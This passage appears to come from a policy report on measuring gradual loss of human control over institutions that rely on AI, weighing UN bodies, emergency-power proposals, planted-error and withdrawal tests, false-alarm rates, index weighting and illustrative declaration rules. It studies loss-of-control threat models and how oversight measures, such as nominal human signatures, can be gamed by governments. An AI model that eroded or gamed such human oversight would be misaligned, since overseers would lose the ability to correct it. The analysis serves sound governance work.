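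UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to describing disempowerment when the panel published its report. He warned that unless countries agree on common rules, progress in AI will leave governments and the public with less influence over the results (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A Secretary-General can give such a warning at any time, but without agreed criteria it is only an opinion. Guterres is also about to leave office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives he announced in Geneva, which concern child safety, capacity-building, funding and environmental transparency.

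| | UN panel | Global Dialogue | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts | UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society | More than 100 experts, including government nominees |
| What they can ask for | Informal advice from other experts | Written contributions and talks between governments | Comments from reviewers |
| Can they compel data? | No | No | No |
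| What they produce | An annual report and thematic briefs | A co-chairs' summary | A synthesis of research |
| Can they make a finding with legal consequences? | No | No | No |

The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. That would be a good occasion to propose a short list of indicators.

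The future of both UN bodies is uncertain, however. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution calls for annual meetings but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It leaves the General Assembly to consider, at its 82nd session beginning in September 2027, whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. An annual series of indicators that began in 2027 could therefore lose its publisher after one edition.

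### Proposals for an AI emergency

Some researchers have instead asked what governments should do once an AI crisis begins. The most detailed proposal is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a strong global agreement nearly impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly make one possible, so governments should prepare the necessary laws and agreements now.

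They recommend national emergency powers that take effect automatically when predefined "trigger" conditions are met. A government could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how an AI system operates, and activate international channels for crisis response. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers. The table compares this idea with their other proposals and with the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish.

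| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence | Could it apply without a sudden event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency powers | Conditions defined in advance | The government sets them, and activation is automatic | Data requests and temporary restrictions | Yes, if one condition is a slow-moving indicator |
| International "red lines" | An agreed unacceptable risk, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons | States agree the lines, and institutions apply them | Prepared protocols, such as threat reporting | Yes, if states define a line for a slow harm |
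| Ready-made treaty | A crisis that creates political support | Governments | Obligations that states have already drafted | Perhaps, if support grows for another reason |
| Circuit breaker in an AI system | A dangerous output | The developer sets the condition | The system interrupts the output | No |
| Company safety framework | A model reaches a set capability | The company | Extra safeguards or restricted access | Yes, but it measures the model's abilities |

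Wilkinson and colleagues do not give a numerical trigger for the national powers. A government could set one for a slow harm, for example that officials catch fewer than half of planted errors in three consecutive annual tests. Someone would still have to certify the figure, even if the trigger were automatic, and the dispute over malnutrition data in Gaza shows how contentious that can be.

The proposed powers would also need to change. A data request would help whether disempowerment was fast or slow, because it could show which offices had stopped checking their software. A temporary restriction might do harm if officials could no longer handle the cases themselves. If expertise was being lost slowly, a better response would be a legal duty to retrain staff and pass a withdrawal test before automating anything else.

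Wilkinson and colleagues expect crises to produce lasting agreements when the harm is undeniable, affects all the major powers equally, and falls in a field with respected experts and working institutions. With gradual disempowerment, even the first condition would be hard to meet. The researchers acknowledge that climate change, another slow harm, has so far led only to inadequate commitments.

In 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs, chemicals used mainly in cooling, through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft had been ready for years. HFCs warm the climate gradually, so the amendment shows that governments can make a binding agreement on a slow harm without a single disaster forcing them to. But they could amend a treaty they already had, and they could measure HFCs in tonnes. Anyone drafting a similar agreement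 on human control of AI would have neither advantage.

In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could be valuable if an AI system attacked a power grid, but neither government seems likely to use it to report gradual changes, such as its judges becoming slightly less able to decide cases without AI.

### Who could create a power to declare

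A General Assembly resolution would be enough to create a formal finding. The Assembly set the panel's terms and can change them, most naturally when it reviews the panel in its 82nd session. It could adopt a list of indicators and thresholds, ask the panel to report on them every year, and require a debate whenever a country crosses a threshold. A finding that a country had crossed one would be a declaration, although its only consequence would be the debate. The panel would stay out of policy because governments would choose the thresholds and the panel would only apply them.

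The Assembly could not force a government to provide its figures, because its resolutions are generally not binding on member states. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, and in 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and a slow decline in human influence would be an unusual subject for a body that deals mainly with wars.

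A treaty could require member states to run tests, publish the results and admit inspectors. It could also specify which official makes the declaration and what duties follow. States would still need national laws to obtain data from companies. Wilkinson and colleagues think enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for now, because the United States prefers to regulate at home, if at all, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. The Chinese objection applies less to these tests, because an inspector can plant errors in a benefits office's caseload without seeing how the model works. But the results might embarrass the government, which gives it a different reason to refuse.

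Giving an existing agency another task could be quicker if the task fits its mandate. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's digital technology office, ODET, develop protocols for cross-border incidents. For slow harms, the Financial Stability Board could ask its members to report how long banks need to switch AI suppliers. Under an existing International Labour Organization convention, ratifying states publish statistics on jobs and wages. The organization could also develop a standard survey of who makes decisions at work.

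Each agency could make findings only about its own field. A bank regulator's finding about suppliers would not cover courts, and a labour survey would not show whether voters could still influence their government. An agency would also need its members' consent for any new power to bind them. A new international organisation would also have limited reach if few countries joined. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries had joined.

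Measurement could begin before governments settle any of this. The panel can already issue thematic briefs, and it has offered to take on new tasks from member states. It plans briefs on child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work, and may add one on legal and judicial systems. Governments could ask the panel for a brief on measuring human influence that recommends a test for each indicator, then try the tests in a few of their own courts and benefits offices.

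## Testing the indicators against declaration criteria

A government that stands to lose from a declaration will probably attack the figures behind it, as Israel did over famine in Gaza. Anyone assessing human influence would find their figures harder to defend than famine analysts do, because there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human agency, as RAND acknowledges.

### Six requirements

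The procedures for health emergencies, famine and critical technology suppliers suggest six requirements for an indicator that could support a declaration.

1. It tracks influence and not mere use. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, suggest that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. A high rate of automation is therefore not enough.
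2. It has a baseline. WHO could call the spread of polio extraordinary in 2014 because it knew how rare the virus had become.
3. It means much the same in every country. Malnutrition rates do, but totals of government AI systems don't, because each register has its own definitions.
4. It has a defensible threshold, so that a government just over the line can't fairly call the line arbitrary.
5. It resists manipulation by the people it might embarrass, including those who can keep inspectors out.
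6. It gives warning while people can still reverse the change. The death rate that defines famine fails this requirement.

The table rates the six indicators on the assumption that testers plant errors among government decisions and that professionals take withdrawal tests. Without those tests, the rows for government and expertise would look much more like the row for economic decisions.

| Indicator | Influence, not mere use | Baseline | Comparable across countries | Defensible threshold | Resists manipulation | Early warning |
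|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition metrics | Partial: count votes but miss agenda control | Partial: clear for one board, missing for a country | Partial: only for bodies with written voting rules | Good: AI systems can win alone, or humans cannot | Poor: people can vote as the AI suggests | Partial: control can shift before any seat does |
| AI's share of economic decisions | Poor: omits who sets the AI's limits | Poor: no country has a series | Poor: no agreed unit of decision | Poor: no level has a known effect | Poor: firms can split or merge decisions | Partial: rises early, but also when nothing is wrong |
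| Conversation records | Partial: cover judgement but not power | Partial: one ordinary week at one company | Poor: chatbots and their users differ | Poor: nobody has linked a rate to lasting harm | Partial: the supplier controls the data | Partial: can show a rise but not its cause |
| AI's share of government decisions | Good: planted errors show whether officials correct the AI | Poor: no government publishes results | Partial: cases and errors vary | Partial: an office could use its error rate before automation | Partial: only if outsiders choose the errors | Good: a fall shows while officials can still intervene |
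| Expertise | Partial: shows ability to take over, not authority | Partial: hospitals have past records, most courts don't | Poor: patients and cases differ | Partial: the emergency workload sets a minimum | Partial: examiners must prevent secret AI use | Good: trainee numbers fall years before staff numbers |
| Supplier dependence | Partial: mostly shows power among people | Partial: a few surveys of banks | Partial: common registers only in EU finance | Good: switching must be faster than the service can wait | Partial: drills are reliable, firms' estimates less so | Good: firms can test it before a failure |

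No indicator rates well on every criterion, and the best ratings mostly go to tests that hardly anyone has run. None is rated "good" in the baseline column.

Theory gives some reason to expect thresholds but does not give their values. In an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, summarised by MIT, AI discourages people from learning for themselves, which erodes the knowledge their community shares. When the AI is very accurate, this loss outweighs the benefit to individuals, and there can be a tipping point. But an inspector could not use this model to set a pass mark for radiologists, because nobody has measured the threshold in a real country.

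### Thresholds without past cases

Economists who study banking crises choose their thresholds by looking at past crises. One of their main indicators is the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which a country's debt, as a percentage of national output, exceeds its long-run trend. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), examined 30 crises and chose a threshold of 9 percentage points. In 80% of the crises, the gap had passed that threshold in the previous three years.

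For Britain, a threshold of 9 gives warning of both crises, in 1991 and 2007, along with some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 gives fewer false alarms but misses the 2007 crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that even with well-chosen thresholds, a breach leads to a crisis only about half the time.

Nobody can calibrate an indicator of gradual disempowerment against past cases, because there are none. Its accuracy has to be assumed, and even a generous assumption produces many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of 190 countries, or 9.5 on average, are truly losing human control of their main institutions. A test with 90% sensitivity would correctly flag about 8.6 of them. With 95% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 180.5 countries, or about 9. Roughly half of the 18 or so flagged countries would therefore be false alarms. If only 1% of countries were truly affected,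 the test would flag about 11, nine of them wrongly.

A real test would probably do worse. The false-alarm rate assumed here is less than 6% of the detection rate, compared with about 12% for the best indicator in the banking study, which combined two measures.

One remedy is to require two positive results in a row. If the errors in different years were independent, this would flag 7.7 of the affected countries, on average, and wrongly flag only about 0.5 unaffected ones. A slow harm may allow time to wait an extra year, while an epidemic doesn't. But the errors would probably not be independent, since courts that keep unusual records this year will keep them next year too.

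The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2013 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that indicators should be judged by the decision a policymaker faces, including its advantages and drawbacks. Nine false alarms do little harm if each only brings a visit from inspectors, but if they oblige nine countries to switch off their benefits software, people who depend on those payments may go without them.

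The banking research also found signals that fade before a crisis begins. House prices tend to surge about two years before a crisis, then slow or fall in the final year, when it is hard to tell a welcome correction from the last stage of a boom. Appeals against automated decisions might behave similarly, rising as software refuses more claims and falling once claimants give up. A review body that relied on appeals would then report the fall as an improvement.

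### One index for everything

Combining the indicators into a single index would be convenient. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, reports the argument that a single summary figure attracts journalists and, through them, policymakers. It also describes the weights used to combine indicators as "essentially value judgements", whichever statistical method produces them.

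Suppose an index scores two components from 0 to 100: how well officials catch wrong AI recommendations, and how easily public services could change AI suppliers. Country A scores 80 on the first and 20 on the second. Country B scores 40 and 50.

| Method | Country A | Country B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 45 | A |
| 30% for review, 70% for suppliers | 38 | 47 | B |
| Geometric mean (square root of the two scores multiplied together) | 40 | 45 | B |
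| Equal weights, with a second supplier measure that gives the same scores | 40 | 47 | B |

Country A ranks higher only if review has more than about 43% of the weight. Equal weights don't settle the ranking either. The geometric mean weights both scores equally but penalises uneven performance, and adding another measure of supplier dependence raises the suppliers' share of the index to two-thirds. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking only because each country scores higher on one component.

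The numbers also don't show what each country needs to do. Under equal weights, Country A's good officials offset its dependence on a supplier it can't easily replace, even though they could do little to help it find another. The OECD advises against ordinary averages when a gain in one dimension shouldn't make up for a loss in another. Giving more weight to the most reliable data, another common method, would favour whatever is easiest to measure. An index of gradual disempowerment weighted this way could consist largely of wages and AI adoption, with little about control.

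Another OECD publication, *Composite Indicators of Country Performance*, warns that such indices can be misleading and easily manipulated. The separate components would be less striking but much easier to check. If a review body publishes an index, it should recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights and report which countries change rank.

### A signature on every decision

Suppose a government decides a million benefit claims a year, 600,000 of them by software alone, and an international review will flag any country where software alone decides more than half. The government hires five officials to sign the 600,000 decisions. Over 200 working days, each official signs 600 a day, or one every 42 seconds of a seven-hour day. The share of claims decided by software alone falls from 60% to zero, though the same software still produces the same answers.

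This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes." A signature used to be good evidence of human judgement because the official who signed a form had usually worked through the case, but officials can add signatures without doing that work.

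A tight budget is enough to make quick signatures attractive, even if the government is acting in good faith. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the government would need about 107 officials instead of five. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, explains that meaningful oversight demands the time, attention and expertise that AI was supposed to free up.

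In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps aren't rare enough, aiming for an extreme score can make things worse. A report that exactly 0% of decisions are automated may therefore deserve more suspicion than a report of 20%.

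The signatures could well be harmful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that some rights under EU data protection law, including the right to an explanation, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Claimants could lose that protection if a nominal reviewer is involved. The decisions may also get worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which adding people to an AI system that outperformed them tended to reduce its accuracy.

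A better indicator would measure what the officials can do. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements like this one "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to exercise independent judgement. Planted errors would quickly expose the five officials. Governments could game this test too, for instance by tipping off staff before the planted cases arrive, so testers would need to vary the errors and the dates. They would also need to repeat the test, because reviewers who do well at first may get worse through what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

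### Two illustrative rules

The two rules below are illustrations of how a body might turn indicators into findings. No government or agency has proposed them.

The first illustration adapts the tests for a PHEIC. An authorised body could make a declaration if all three conditions held:

- an extraordinary event has damaged people's ability to control an essential service;
- it puts other countries at risk through AI systems or suppliers that they share;
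- it may require a coordinated international response.

The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 comes closest to meeting the declaration criteria. It happened on a specific date, affected users in many countries, and exposed a dependence that most of them could not fix alone. But it fails the first condition because no essential service is known to have slipped out of human control. If that condition required only an extraordinary event involving AI, the order would pass, and the first declaration of disempowerment would be about an event in which officials showed that they could switch AI off.

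The AI system's appointment to the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund also has a clear date, but it poses no evident risk to other countries. The rise in potentially disempowering conversations with Claude involves a model that people use in many countries, but it is hard to call the rise an event because it took months and its cause is unclear.

Nothing known today would therefore justify a declaration under this rule. That may be the right result, but the rule might never allow a declaration. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to monitor AI for loss of control, warns that gradual institutional compromise "may never produce a discrete crisis point". Counting a failed withdrawal test at an essential service as the required event would partly solve this, but only if someone ran the tests.

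The alternative rule is a graded scale. Each year, reviewers would compare three results with the country's own baseline: the share of planted errors that officials catch, the share of essential work that staff can handle without AI, and the time services need to change AI suppliers. A result would count as worse only if it had moved beyond the margin of error for two years running. The rule reflects Boudreaux's view, in the interview with RAND, that the trend matters most.

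| Grade | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No result is worse | Review again next year |
| 1 | One result is worse | The government publishes an explanation |
| 2 | Two results are worse | Affected services retrain staff before automating more |
| 3 | All three are worse, and staff could not take over an essential service within a year | The body may make a declaration |
| Not assessed | Data are missing | Reviewers name the missing tests |

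Requiring several results to worsen together should reduce false alarms. If each of the three tests were as accurate as the one in the earlier example, with independent errors, at least two results would worsen in about 9.2 of the 9.5 affected countries and in 1.3 of the others. Using real data in the banking study, Aldasoro and colleagues reduced the ratio of false alarms to correct warnings from 22% to 12% by requiring a recent surge in property prices as well as high debt payments. However, independence is a strong assumption. One round of budget cuts could remove experienced officials, end training and stop work on a backup supplier, which would worsen all three results even if the country had adopted no new AI.

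Current evidence would leave every country "not assessed". The British figures on outside suppliers don't show how long banks would take to switch, the Polish colonoscopy results come from only four clinics, and there are no results from planted errors. *Who's in Charge?* found that moderate vulnerability had risen by November 2025 to about 4% of the Claude conversations that users rated, but a company-wide trend can't be used to grade a country.

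The scale would also have two drawbacks. At first, only the few countries that had run the tests could receive a bad grade, so governments might prefer not to test. Publishing "not assessed" as prominently as the grades would reduce that temptation. Second, a country that had lost most of its expertise before its first test would have such a low baseline that it might stay at grade 0 indefinitely. Reviewers could prevent this by adding a minimum score, but they would then have to defend a threshold again.

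### A declaration or a scheduled review

The strongest argument for a declaration is that it draws attention. Famine gets far more attention than the phases just below it, and an annual table of grades could easily go unread. A declaration can also trigger legal duties, as when the EU designates a critical technology supplier. For slow harms, it also sets a time for action. Otherwise, a government can put off retraining its judges every year with a reasonable excuse, because retraining is expensive and one more year rarely makes an obvious difference.

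These advantages depend on the declaration being believable. If half of the first 18 declarations were wrong, the governments concerned and everyone else would have good reason to ignore the next one. A correct declaration could also gradually lose its force if it lasted for decades, as the polio emergency might.

A scheduled review doesn't need anyone to decide that an emergency has begun. It also builds the baselines that are missing today, even in years when it finds nothing. But governments can ignore it, so the grades would need consequences in national law or a treaty.

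International banking standards use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The extra amount grows with the gap and reaches its maximum when the gap passes 10 percentage points, and no one has to declare a credit emergency. Regulators can apply the same idea to expertise. Suppose an office's officials caught 80% of planted errors in the first year, and for every 10 points the rate falls, they must decide another 5% of cases without AI. At 60%, they would decide 10% of cases without it. If the fall turned out to be a false alarm, some decisions would have been slower and officials would have had some extra practice.

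Graded findings with these kinds of duties fit the present evidence better than a general declaration. Aldasoro and colleagues treat even their most serious signals as the first step in a broader analysis, although they had 30 crises to learn from. A declaration could still make sense for a narrower finding that a test can establish. If a country's payment system failed a withdrawal test and had no backup supplier, an authorised body could declare that the system lacked a working fallback without judging how close the country was to losing control of its economy.
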